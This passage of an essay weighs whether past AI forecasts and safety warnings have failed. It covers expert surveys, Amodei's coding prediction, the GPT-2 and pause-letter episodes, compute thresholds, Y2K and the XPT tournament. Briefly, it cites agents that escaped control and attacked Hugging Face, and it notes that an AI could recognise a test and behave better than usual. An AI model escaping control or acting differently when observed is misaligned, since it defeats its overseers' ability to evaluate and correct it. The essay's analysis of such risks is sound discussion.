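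Experts still thought this unlikely a year beforehand. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys several hundred specialists and superforecasters about AI. In August and September 2025, its experts gave AI a 10% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium problem by 2027 and a 20% chance by 2030, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). One expert cited the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that we were "very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about these problems. Those who gave higher odds often cited Demis Hassabis, who had said in January 2025 that Google DeepMind and a team of mathematicians might solve one within a year and a half. His timing was off by a couple of months, and a rival company did it first.

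The forecasts for 2027 may still count as successes for the doubters. LEAP's question requires the Clay Institute to have accepted the solution, and the institute's rules require at least two years between publication and acceptance. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster interviewed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, noticed this and gave a 2% chance for 2027 but 40% for 2030. He will almost certainly be right about 2027, but because his 2% reflects the Clay Institute's waiting period, anyone who quoted it as a forecast of what AI could do would be misled.

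### Did AI write 90% of the code?

Dario Amodei's forecast about programming is the best-known recent prediction that came true too late, if at all. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* on March 10, 2025, he said he thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in "three to six months" and might be writing "essentially all" of it in twelve months. The first deadline fell in September 2025 at the latest, and the second in March 2026.

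He didn't specify whose code he meant. Fortune (2025) took him to mean 90% of all new code, which is the natural reading because he was answering a question about jobs across the economy. On that reading, the forecast almost certainly failed, because even Anthropic seems to have reached 90% only in 2026. It is hard to tell whether the forecast has come true since, because nobody counts all the world's code.

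A more generous reading is that Amodei was describing his own company, where engineers adopted AI early. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an investors' note from the second quarter of that year, reported that more than 80% of the company's production code went through its model Claude. Anthropic's October 2026 filing for its stock-market listing put the figure for September at over 90%, which LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) used as its headline. On these figures, the forecast came true at Anthropic about a year after the deadline.

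So Amodei was wrong on either reading, but the size of his error depends on how one measures it. He predicted it would take six months at most, and it took about eighteen. Simon and Newell predicted a computer chess champion within ten years, and it took nearly forty. Both took three to four times as long as predicted, but for a government deciding how soon to prepare, a forecast that is off by one year is far more useful than one that is off by thirty.

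A 90% share can also mean that AI has added a lot of new code, rather than taken over 90% of what programmers used to do. PitchBook reports that Anthropic's engineers were shipping eight times as much code a day as they did between 2021 and 2024. Suppose an engineer who used to write 100 lines a day still writes 100 but now ships 800. AI's share is then 700 ÷ 800, or 87.5%.

Amodei allowed for some of this. Right after making the forecast, he said that programmers would still have to decide what a program was for, how its parts fitted together and whether the design was secure, and that they would be more productive for a while as a result. People who quote the 90% figure usually leave this out, just as people who quote Hinton usually leave out his mention of ten years.

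On the same evening Amodei made a much larger forecast, saying he was 70% or 80% confident that within two to four years AI would match Nobel Prize winners in many fields and do anything a person can do on a computer. The earliest of those dates is March 2027, so it is too soon to score this forecast. He later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that progress had gone "about as I expected", give or take a year or two. With that margin his coding forecast would count as correct, which is a good reason to have someone other than the forecaster do the scoring.

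### Forecasts that were too optimistic or too sceptical

Other enthusiasts' forecasts have been less accurate than Amodei's, especially for machines that have to move around. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. At the end of 2024, driverless taxis from Waymo, a rival company, provided about 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips, according to a baseline that the Forecasting Research Institute gave its panel. Musk has also predicted AGI by the end of 2026, which is less than a month away and is the earliest date listed in *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*.

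Hinton's forecast about radiologists' jobs is one of these failures, but sceptics have been just as clearly wrong about capability. In March 2022 the psychologist Gary Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in the magazine *Nautilus*. The essay opened with Hinton's remark as an example of hype and suggested that the gains from making models larger might already be running out. Minerva's large improvement on MATH came less than four months later. GPT-4 followed within a year, and Steinhardt attributes its gains on MMLU mainly to scale.

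Marcus was right that these systems would remain unreliable about facts, and language models still make things up. He also wanted researchers to combine neural networks with symbolic methods, and some recent work in mathematics does pair a language model with software that checks proofs. But he was wrong that progress was "hitting a wall", because it sped up.

Yann LeCun made a more specific mistake in a January 2022 interview with Lex Fridman. Everyone knows that if you push a table, an object resting on it moves too, but LeCun thought that no text explained this and that even a "GPT-5000" trained only on text would never learn it. Chatbots were answering such questions correctly within about a year. His broader view, that language models alone won't reach human-level intelligence, is still open, and the newest models learn from images as well as text.

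Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who used to run MIT's AI laboratory, has set a better example than most people on either side. On January 1, 2018, he published a long list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, robots and space travel, and he has scored them every January since. He was right that driverless cars would spread far more slowly than carmakers were promising. He also predicted that the "next big thing" in AI after deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He counts large language models as a hit, which is generous because they are a form of deep learning.

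Brooks has also been too sceptical. He predicted no driverless taxi service in a major American city would let passengers choose any pick-up and drop-off point before 2032, even within a limited area. Waymo was offering roughly that in San Francisco by 2024. Brooks objects that people still help the cars remotely when they get stuck, so a strict scorer could leave the forecast unresolved. But Brooks shouldn't be allowed to save his forecast with a strict definition of "driverless" if Amodei isn't allowed to choose a convenient definition of "the code".

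### How fast is AI improving now?

Recent forecasts have tended to run too slow. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. In April 2026, the best model had a time horizon of 1.5 hours at 80% success. LEAP's experts gave a median forecast of 3.4 hours for the end of the year. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported a model at 3.1 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

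In November METR reported that public models could do tasks of up to 27 hours at the easier standard of 50% success, up from about one hour in March 2025. That is nearly five doublings in 20 months, or about one every four months, and METR puts the current doubling time at 3.6 months. METR has replaced some of the tasks with harder ones. The tasks are largely software problems, so the figures are weak evidence of how quickly AI could learn to run a hospital ward.

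A test designed to be hard for AI lasted only slightly longer than LEAP's forecast. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve all of its unfamiliar puzzle environments, but the best models scored under 1%. By November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% under the same conditions and 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models.

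Over the past decade, the typical researcher in the AI Impacts surveys and most forecasters in Steinhardt's contests underestimated progress in AI capabilities, so it is wrong to say that AI scientists always exaggerate. That criticism fits some company leaders much better, as well as forecasts about cars, hospitals and other parts of the physical world. It also fits the 1950s and 1960s, when Simon and Minsky expected too much too soon. People who discount every claim about AI's future abilities because of Simon and Minsky are correcting for overestimation, although the recent bias has been toward underestimation.

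Hinton's revisions follow the recent pattern. He has repeatedly brought forward the date when he expects AI to become dangerous, so in his view his earlier dates were too late. The new date could still be wrong, since people can overreact to a surprise.

A run of underestimates also does not show that AI will cause a catastrophe, because none of these forecasts was about whether people could control it. But faster progress than expected would leave them less time to find out. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) argues that unpredictability makes every other risk worse, because safety measures lag when abilities arrive earlier than experts expect. An audience that has learned from the radiology story to expect delays would be badly prepared for abilities that arrive early.

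## Have earlier warnings been false alarms?

Critics also complain that people who warn about AI have already raised the alarm over particular models, and nothing happened. At a New York Times conference in December 2024, the columnist Kevin Roose said that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem", because companies keep releasing new systems without the world ending. If the critics are right, those failed warnings should hurt the credibility of current ones more than Hinton's forecast about radiologists does, because his forecast was about what AI would be able to do and only indirectly about danger.

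### What did the AI alarms claim?

The oldest alarm that critics regularly cite was over GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced on February 14, 2019. The company withheld the full model and released a much smaller one. People now joke that OpenAI was frightened by a toy, because GPT-2 often needed several attempts to produce a good passage and sometimes described fires burning under water.

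OpenAI's stated fears were fairly modest. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company worried that people would use such models to write misleading news, impersonate others online and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. The announcement mentions neither extinction nor loss of control. Dario Amodei and six co-authors called the decision an experiment and wrote that they were not sure it was right.

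In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard (2019) reported the next day, in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, that academics who worked on language had reacted mostly negatively and that some suspected OpenAI of seeking publicity. OpenAI then released larger versions in stages and published the full model in November 2019. By then it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse", although researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI still expected misuse to become more likely as such models wrote better.

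OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 was probably a false alarm about that model, but it was right about language models in general, because spammers and propagandists have since used better models for the purposes OpenAI listed. The episode is some evidence that OpenAI misjudged when a model would become dangerous, but not evidence about extinction, which nobody at OpenAI had predicted.

A broader warning followed in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting Bengio and Russell, according to its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). More than 30,000 people signed it, including Bengio, Russell, Elon Musk and Gary Marcus, but Hinton did not.

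The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) raises the most serious risks as questions, such as whether we should "risk loss of control of our civilization". It gives no probability or date for a catastrophe, and the six months it mentions are the length of the proposed pause. In the FAQs, the institute wrote that human-level AI might come sooner than many people expected, but added that "perhaps we, and many others, are wrong about this".

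No laboratory paused. The Internet Governance Project (2026), a policy research group, treats the letter as a failed alarm. It describes the letter as a call to pause before runaway AI destroyed humanity, and points out that three years later "humans are still around". The letter never claimed that stronger models would kill everyone by 2026, so humanity's survival does not refute it. The letter did imply that training such models without new safeguards was too risky. Three years of stronger models without a catastrophe are mild evidence that the risk in those years was low.

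The same article, published in June 2026, claims that most "doomers" have retreated from predicting extinction to predicting mass unemployment. Three months later, Hinton and Hubinger defended estimates of about 10% for extinction within a decade. The article also argues that a pause is impractical, because it would need the consent of every important government and company, and rivals such as the United States and China would not trust each other to keep to it. This objection has held up better, but it doesn't bear on whether AI is dangerous.

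Some of the people the letter was addressed to have since moved closer to its position. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that the world should have the option to slow or pause developing the most advanced AI. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" that development, according to Fortune (2026). In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), discusses a proposal under which laboratories would stop at agreed limits until they could better understand and monitor their models. These people may be wrong too, but they have seen the newest models and evidently don't think events have discredited the idea of a pause.

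### Thresholds for regulation

Critics also cite proposals to regulate models above a set amount of training computation, which developers count in arithmetic operations. Nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will be before training it, so lawmakers have used computation as a rough guide. Both the European Union's AI Act and a 2023 US executive order set such thresholds, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. The US order, which President Trump has since revoked, required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, describe compute thresholds as a proxy for identifying models that might be dangerous and deserve more attention from regulators.

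Some safety groups wanted much lower thresholds. In 2023 The Future Society, a nonprofit, put models trained with 10²³ to 10²⁶ operations in a class that could threaten human existence if their goals differed badly from what people intended. It wanted their developers to undergo outside audits and withdraw any model they could not prove trustworthy. But Meta had already let anyone download Llama 2, which was trained with more than 10²³ operations. A post carried by Ben's Bites (2024) complains that many safety organisations had called for rules that would have criminalised publishing models already in public use.

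The complaint is fair, because Llama 2 caused no catastrophe and withdrawing it would have deprived many people of a useful tool for little gain in safety. But setting a threshold for inspection isn't the same as predicting disaster. Lawmakers can require extra checks on lorries above a certain weight without predicting that those lorries will crash.

The record shows that computation is a poor measure of danger, and the people who relied on it have erred towards too little caution as well as too much. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some of the most capable, had used no more than 10²⁶ operations. The old American rule would have missed them, though they can do far more than any model of 2023. In the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) called this "really bad news" for international agreements that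 rely on monitoring computation. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) had already advised regulators to keep updating their thresholds and to combine them with other measures.

### Has any dated prediction of AI catastrophe failed?

Critics often say that predictions of AI catastrophe have failed. In early 2025, Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, who writes about AI safety, looked for a specific example. She first checked five published accusations of crying wolf, and none of them cited one. She then asked people on Twitter for examples.

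None of the examples Hastings-Woodhouse received met her standard. People suggested GPT-2 and the low computation thresholds. One person said that StopAI, a protest group, had once claimed on its website that any model trained with more than 10²³ operations risked sudden human extinction, but later deleted the claim. She could not confirm this, but she found it plausible and considered it the clearest example of crying wolf. Others named Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that an AI system could suddenly improve itself and take power from humanity. He refuses to say when this might happen, which she admits could be either a virtue or an enormous cop-out.

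She acknowledges that her search has weaknesses, since most of her followers agree with her about AI, fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, and nobody could prove that no such prediction exists without checking everything safety advocates have ever said. Only a definite prediction can fail her standard, so people who make vague claims will have few refuted predictions, just as careful people will. Her result therefore counts against critics who speak of a long list of failures, including Sacks with his "Doomer narratives", but it doesn't show that the warnings have passed any test.

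One of the accusations was against Hinton. In 2023 he predicted that AI smarter than people would arrive in 5 to 20 years, which means between 2028 and 2043. Hastings-Woodhouse concludes that nobody can credibly accuse him of crying wolf until 2043. She is right that the forecast has not failed, but listeners need not wait until 2043 to start doubting it. Suppose someone gives a 90% chance that such AI will arrive in those fifteen years, with each year equally likely, and a 10% chance that it will come later or never:

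- If it hasn't arrived by 2038, a third of the window is left. The forecast keeps 30 of its original 90 points against 10 for the alternative, so belief in it should fall to 75%.
- If it hasn't arrived by 2042, one year is left. The forecast keeps 6 points against 10, so belief should fall to about 38%.

Hastings-Woodhouse sets a stricter deadline for her own side. She thinks it will be fair to say that safety advocates cried wolf if AI capable of taking power from humanity has not emerged within ten years at most.

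Marcus, who signed the pause letter, argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that the loudest "doomers" oversold today's AI and made the companies that build it more powerful. He too fears that warnings will lose credibility and that people will ignore them when human-level AI does arrive.

### What if a warning keeps coming too early?

The blogger Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* that even if safety advocates have worried about every generation of models, this would not discredit them. He imagines a patient who wants to take 100 mg of an experimental drug. The doctor advises against it because nobody knows whether the drug is safe. The patient takes it anyway and is fine, so the doctor advises against going higher. The same thing happens at 250 mg and 500 mg. The patient decides the doctor is a fraud who has been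 wrong three times, takes 1,000 mg, and dies.

The doctor never predicted that any particular dose would kill, only that it might. Alexander shows how little three safe outcomes should change a listener's mind with another example, the fear that Russia might use a nuclear weapon if the United States sent Ukraine new kinds of arms. He compares a theory that each new kind of weapon carries a 2% risk of a nuclear strike with a theory that it carries none. The calculation is the same as for Hinton's 10%, but with three trials. On the 2% theory, the chance of three outcomes without a strike is 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98, or about 0.941. Someone who started out evenly split should therefore lower their belief in that theory from 50% to 0.941 ÷ (0.941 + 1), or 48.5%. It would take 35 outcomes without a strike to lower it to a third.

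This defense works only for people who state low probabilities. Alexander contrasts them with an imaginary pundit, Penny Panic, who announces before every election that the Republicans will end democracy if they win. If she puts the chance at 90% each time, then on her theory democracy had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of surviving three Republican victories (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If it survives all three, a listener who initially gave her theory a 50% chance should lower that to about 0.1%. By the same reasoning, anyone who said that the successor to GPT-4 would almost certainly kill everyone has lost nearly all credibility. Neither OpenAI in 2019 nor the pause letter said anything like that.

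Alexander's doctor also has a stronger case than Penny because every drug is lethal at some dose, so the danger has to appear eventually as the dose rises, whereas nothing makes a dictatorship more likely with each election. Alexander thinks AI is more like the drug, because he would be surprised if AI still couldn't hack important systems or help terrorists in the year 2500.

He need not have waited so long in the case of hacking, as the 2026 attack on Hugging Face showed. But the comparison with a doctor and patient assumes too much when the warning is about extinction, because the doctor and patient agree that a lethal dose exists and disagree only about how large it is. LeCun doesn't accept that there is any level of capability at which AI would wipe people out, so an argument that assumes one will not persuade him.

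Each generation of AI may also make people better prepared for the next. A commenter on the essay suggested that enough people with good AI systems, and practice at stopping attacks, could defeat a more powerful system in the wrong hands. Another commenter doubted that the defenders would all be on the same side. The value of this practice also depends on whether stronger systems fail in the same ways as weaker ones.

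A sceptic may still object that the doctor's reasoning seems to let a warning go on forever. In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, a reader, Satya Benson, asked how many doses the patient would have to survive before the doctor admitted that the drug was harmless. Another commenter answered with an example. Suppose you are 99% sure that something will happen in the next 1,000 days, and think each day equally likely. If it hasn't happened after 500 days, you should still be 98% sure that it will. After 900 days you should be 91% sure, and after 990 days about 50%. Your confidence should fall slowly for most of the period and then quickly near the end.

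That answer works only if the person giving the warning says when the 1,000 days end and sticks to it. If they keep moving the end date, the prediction can never be proved wrong. One commenter thought all warnings about human-level AI were of this kind, and compared them to the biblical line "of that day and hour knoweth no man".

With AI it is also unclear what should count as the dose. Someone might measure it in years, training computation or the quantity of data. The choice matters because, if progress stalled, twenty years without serious trouble would reveal little about the danger of more capable systems. Capability is probably the best measure. Someone who warns about AI could name an ability, such as running a large company for a year without human help, and say how much lower the estimate of risk should be if AI systems acquire it and cause no serious trouble. A sceptic could then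 test the warning without waiting until 2043.

### Coffee, trains and other old fears

The broadest version of the crying-wolf argument draws on false alarms outside AI. According to the blogger algon33, LeCun has compared fears about AI to old fears about coffee. The argument is that people were once afraid of coffee, it turned out to be fine, and so AI probably will be too.

In another essay on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander replies that anyone can pick examples for the other side. People worried too little about tobacco, which killed huge numbers of them, and about lead in petrol, which poisoned children. A hand-picked example, like a list of failed AI forecasts, is almost no evidence of how common baseless fears are. People who bring up coffee haven't taken a random sample of past fears, which would be better evidence.

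Alexander admits that his own side does this too. Stuart Russell likes to tell how the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how one might be possible. Alexander used to find the story persuasive, but he now thinks it shows only that experts are sometimes wrong about what is impossible, which nearly everyone already knew.

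The fear of coffee had some basis. Alexander points out that kings worried coffee houses would breed revolution, and that plotting in them did contribute to revolutions in England and France. Algon33 argues that many other famous scares also came partly true, since machines did put textile workers out of work and books did make people worse at memorising poems. Algon33 thinks the benefits outweighed these harms, and most people would agree. So whether an old warning was a false alarm often depends on how one weighs the harm against the benefits. Extinction is different because nobody would be left to enjoy the benefits.

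After the investor Sarah Guo said people had once seen trains and electricity as the end of the world, Hastings-Woodhouse checked some of the usual examples and found no credible person who had thought so. Victorian doctors speculated that rail travel could drive passengers mad, and New Yorkers in the 1880s feared overhead wires, which were killing people. In 2008 some members of the public thought the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, but physicists assured them it was safe.

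With AI, many of the leading scientists are giving the warning themselves. Her search was informal and she chose the cases, so she may have missed a closer parallel. But a critic who cites past technological panics needs examples in which leading experts wrongly feared extinction, and the panics over trains and coffee don't meet that standard.

### Checking 88 alleged false alarms

Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner tried more systematically to find out how often warnings turn out to be baseless. They studied health and environmental regulation, where critics often say that governments overreact to imaginary dangers. They first published the work with Krayer von Krauss in a 2007 journal article, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. The European Environment Agency published Hansen and Tickner's longer account, *The precautionary principle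 and false alarms*, in 2013.

They searched the literature and interviewed experts for cases that someone had called a false alarm, and found 88. Most came from a few books and reports by critics of regulation. They counted a case as a real false alarm only if regulators had acted against the suspected danger and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more on the scale they used) that the danger did not exist. The table shows how they classified the cases.

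| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
| The evidence was still uncertain | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| The critic had considered only some of the possible harms | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

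The most striking result is that 28 of the dangers critics had listed as imaginary were real, including the hole in the ozone layer, asbestos in schools and second-hand smoke. When a list of past scares appears in an argument about AI, it is worth checking some of the items before accepting it.

But the figure of 4 in 88 undercounts false alarms. The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism was false, and it led some British parents to leave their children unvaccinated. Hansen and Tickner don't count it among their four because no government restricted the vaccine. Some of the 32 uncertain cases may also have been false. If all of them were false, and all 11 that regulators ignored were too, the total would be 47 out of 88, or 53%. The true number is probably well below that, because some of the ignored dangers were real, but it could easily be several times four.

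The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, argues that Hansen and Tickner were too ready to call a risk real. He says, for example, that they counted an assumption that children would swallow contaminated soil as evidence that the dioxin in it was dangerous. Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might classify some cases differently. Their chapter belongs to a series about the harm that follows when governments ignore early warnings, so they may have been inclined to treat doubtful warnings as justified. And because they collected only alleged false alarms, their results could not show what share of all warnings are false, even if they classified every case correctly.

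One of the four shows that a false alarm can be a reasonable warning. In early 1976 a new kind of swine flu infected twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one of them. It resembled the virus that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919, and doctors believed that a new strain always led to a major epidemic. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million Americans were vaccinated, some died as a result, and the epidemic never came.

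Hansen and Tickner think that even in hindsight the decision was not obviously wrong, given what scientists knew. That may be too kind to the officials. One of their advisers had suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic, and the committee never properly discussed the idea. The warning was sound, but the response went further than it needed to. People can likewise take a warning about AI seriously and still reject a particular remedy.

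### False alarm or prevented disaster?

The year 2000 problem, or Y2K, is probably the best-known supposed false alarm in computing. Many programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they would treat 2000 as 1900. Engineers warned of failures in banks, power stations and air traffic control, and some journalists and preachers predicted the collapse of civilisation. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong on January 1, 2000.

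Many people remember the Y2K warnings as a panic over nothing, but many programmers believe their repairs prevented serious damage. The small number of serious failures when the date changed can't settle the matter, because we would expect it whether the danger was imaginary or the repairs worked. Engineers had set the clocks on test systems forward and watched programs fail, so the fault was real. But countries that had done much less to prepare, such as Italy and Russia, also had few serious problems. They may have benefited from software that others had already repaired, or depended less on computers. Even so, their experience suggests that the worst predictions were exaggerated and that some of the money spent on preparations was wasted.

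If governments impose strict controls on AI and no catastrophe follows, people will argue again about whether the controls worked or the danger was never there. Engineers could test for Y2K faults by setting a computer's clock forward. The equivalent for AI would be to test what advanced systems do in a sealed environment without the usual safeguards. That would be harder, because an AI system might recognise the test and behave better than usual, whereas a program can't detect that an engineer has changed the clock.

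People who warned about AI in 2023 can't yet make a strong case that their warnings prevented a catastrophe. No laboratory paused, so the pause they asked for can't explain why none happened in the next three years. Other precautions may have prevented some harm, but anyone who claims this needs to identify a danger that a particular precaution stopped.

### The famines that did not come

Some warnings were wrong. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines in countries such as Bangladesh and Ethiopia killed many people in that decade, but far fewer than he forecast. The world's population has more than doubled since 1968, and food production has grown even faster.

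Ehrlich's warning can't be credited with preventing the disaster, because farmers in India and Pakistan were already planting the high-yield wheat that would do much to feed the region. He had also written that the famines would come whatever emergency programmes anyone started, so if new programmes did prevent them, he was wrong about that too. His defenders can't say that he only described a possibility, because he named the harm, its scale and the decade, and left almost no room for doubt.

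The forecast could have done great damage. Ehrlich supported a proposal to stop sending food aid to countries that seemed beyond saving. He thought India was one of them, but it is now among the world's largest exporters of rice.

Ehrlich's mistake resembles Hinton's about radiologists. Ehrlich, whose speciality was butterflies, knew how populations grow and extended that trend without understanding how plant breeders and farmers would respond. This suggests a serious objection to AI warnings, which is that people who understand the danger may underestimate how well others will adapt to it. Researchers might learn to control AI systems as the systems improve, just as plant breeders raised yields as the population grew.

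How reassuring this is depends on how much time people have to adapt. A bad harvest in one country gave others a reason to grow more food, and the population took decades to double. People could adapt to AI in the same way if its failures began small and grew slowly, but they would have much less chance to do so if the first serious loss of control were permanent.

### Why has no extinction warning ever come true?

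Critics are right that every past prediction of human extinction has failed, but people could never observe any other record, because if one had come true, no one would be left to record it. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect, meaning that people can only collect evidence that is compatible with their being alive to collect it.

Imagine 1,000 planets on which scientists warn that a new technology may kill everyone. On 100 of them, the technology does kill everyone. Historians on the other 900 look back and find that no warning of extinction has ever come true. They would find the same record if the technology had been harmless on all 1,000 planets, so they cannot tell from that record alone whether it killed everyone on a tenth of the planets or on none.

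Some philosophers conclude that survivors should learn nothing from having survived. On that view, a safe decade should not even lower the probability that Hinton's 10% estimate is correct from 50% to 47%. The philosopher John Leslie gave a good reason to doubt this. If fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner and all of them miss, the prisoner should suspect that they missed on purpose, even though he could not have observed his own death. If someone had announced every year for thirty years that humanity had a 90% chance of dying out within twelve months, the survivors would likewise be entitled to stop listening. The selection effect is a reason to be careful about drawing conclusions from a perfect record of failed extinction warnings, but those failures can still make a forecaster less credible.

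It also applies only to disasters that leave no witnesses. People can count how often warnings of smaller catastrophes came true, so it is fair to judge Ehrlich by whether the famines he predicted happened. Alexander notes that prophecies of mass death have sometimes been right, citing the Black Death, the Second World War and AIDS.

Survivors can also look for near misses. If AI systems are likely to escape human control, smaller escapes should probably come first, such as the one in which agents attacked Hugging Face. If AI became far more capable over the next ten years without another such escape, that would be much better evidence against Hinton's warning than all the failed prophecies of extinction in history.

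## Does near-term accuracy show whose long-run estimates to trust?

Nobody can yet score an estimate of the chance that AI will kill everyone by 2100. One obvious substitute is to trust the people who have been right about smaller, sooner events. Hinton's critics rely on this idea when they cite his prediction about radiologists, and so does anyone who trusts superforecasters over AI scientists on extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute set out to test it in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast both kinds of event. So far, participants who did well on the short-run questions have been about as worried about the long run as those who did badly.

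### Who took part, and what did they predict?

Williams, who wrote up the tournament's results on biological risks, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results, reverses the numbers, but a table in Hadshar's article includes answers from 88 superforecasters, so Williams must be right.

The superforecasters had earned that label in a 2015 study or had come near the top in later contests. The institute found its experts by advertising and by approaching university departments, research laboratories and organisations that work on existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Of the 80 experts, 32 specialised in AI and the others in biology, nuclear weapons, climate or long-run risks in general.

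This way of recruiting probably raised the experts' estimates. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Many effective altruists consider preventing extinction one of the most important things anyone can do. A commenter in the same discussion notes that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspects that those who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas. The tournament therefore can't show what a typical AI researcher thinks.

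Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed them with a team from their own group, joined a mixed team, and finally read what other teams had written. They could revise their forecasts at each stage. Most spent dozens of hours on the exercise, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), a report on whether scientific research does more good than harm.

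The institute offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. It couldn't pay anyone for being right about 2100, so for later years it used reciprocal scoring, in which participants earn money by predicting what other participants will forecast. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommended this method because it gives forecasters feedback within days instead of decades. The reasoning is that the best way to guess a careful stranger's answer is to work out the right one. But the method also pays participants for mistakes that other careful people make.

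The table gives each group's median estimates for AI.

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe (more than 10% of people die within five years) | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI (fewer than 5,000 people left) | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from AI | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

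The experts' estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters'. Both estimates were far below Hinton's, since even the experts' 3% over 78 years is a much smaller risk than his 10% over ten. Few participants changed their minds, even though the institute paid them to persuade one another.

Different expectations about when AGI will arrive explain only a little of the gap. Hadshar reports that, in a survey after the tournament, participants were asked to assume AGI by 2070 and estimate the chance of extinction by 2100 again. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1% and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%, which was still six times as high.

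The smallest of these numbers may depend heavily on how the institute asked for them. When it surveyed the general public, people who answered in odds, such as one in a thousand, put the risk of extinction about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute thought the tournament's participants would be less prone to this, because experts had already formed a view and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is likely, but even a thousandth of the effect would be much larger than the difference between the experts and the superforecasters.

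Participants who were good at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of extinction risk, but this may not mean that the lower estimates are better. Hadshar warns that the superforecasters scored well because they were good at predicting other superforecasters, and were no better than the experts at predicting experts. The superforecasters are a fairly small group who have discussed forecasts with each other a lot, so they may simply know each other's views.

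### Who was more accurate?

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, published that September, compares the participants' scores on them. Superforecasters did about as well as experts answering questions in their own field. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant, roughly level with the bottom 3% of participants.

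This near tie hides differences between subjects. The next table, based on Forecasting Research Institute figures, gives the probabilities each group assigned to four AI results that later happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
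| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

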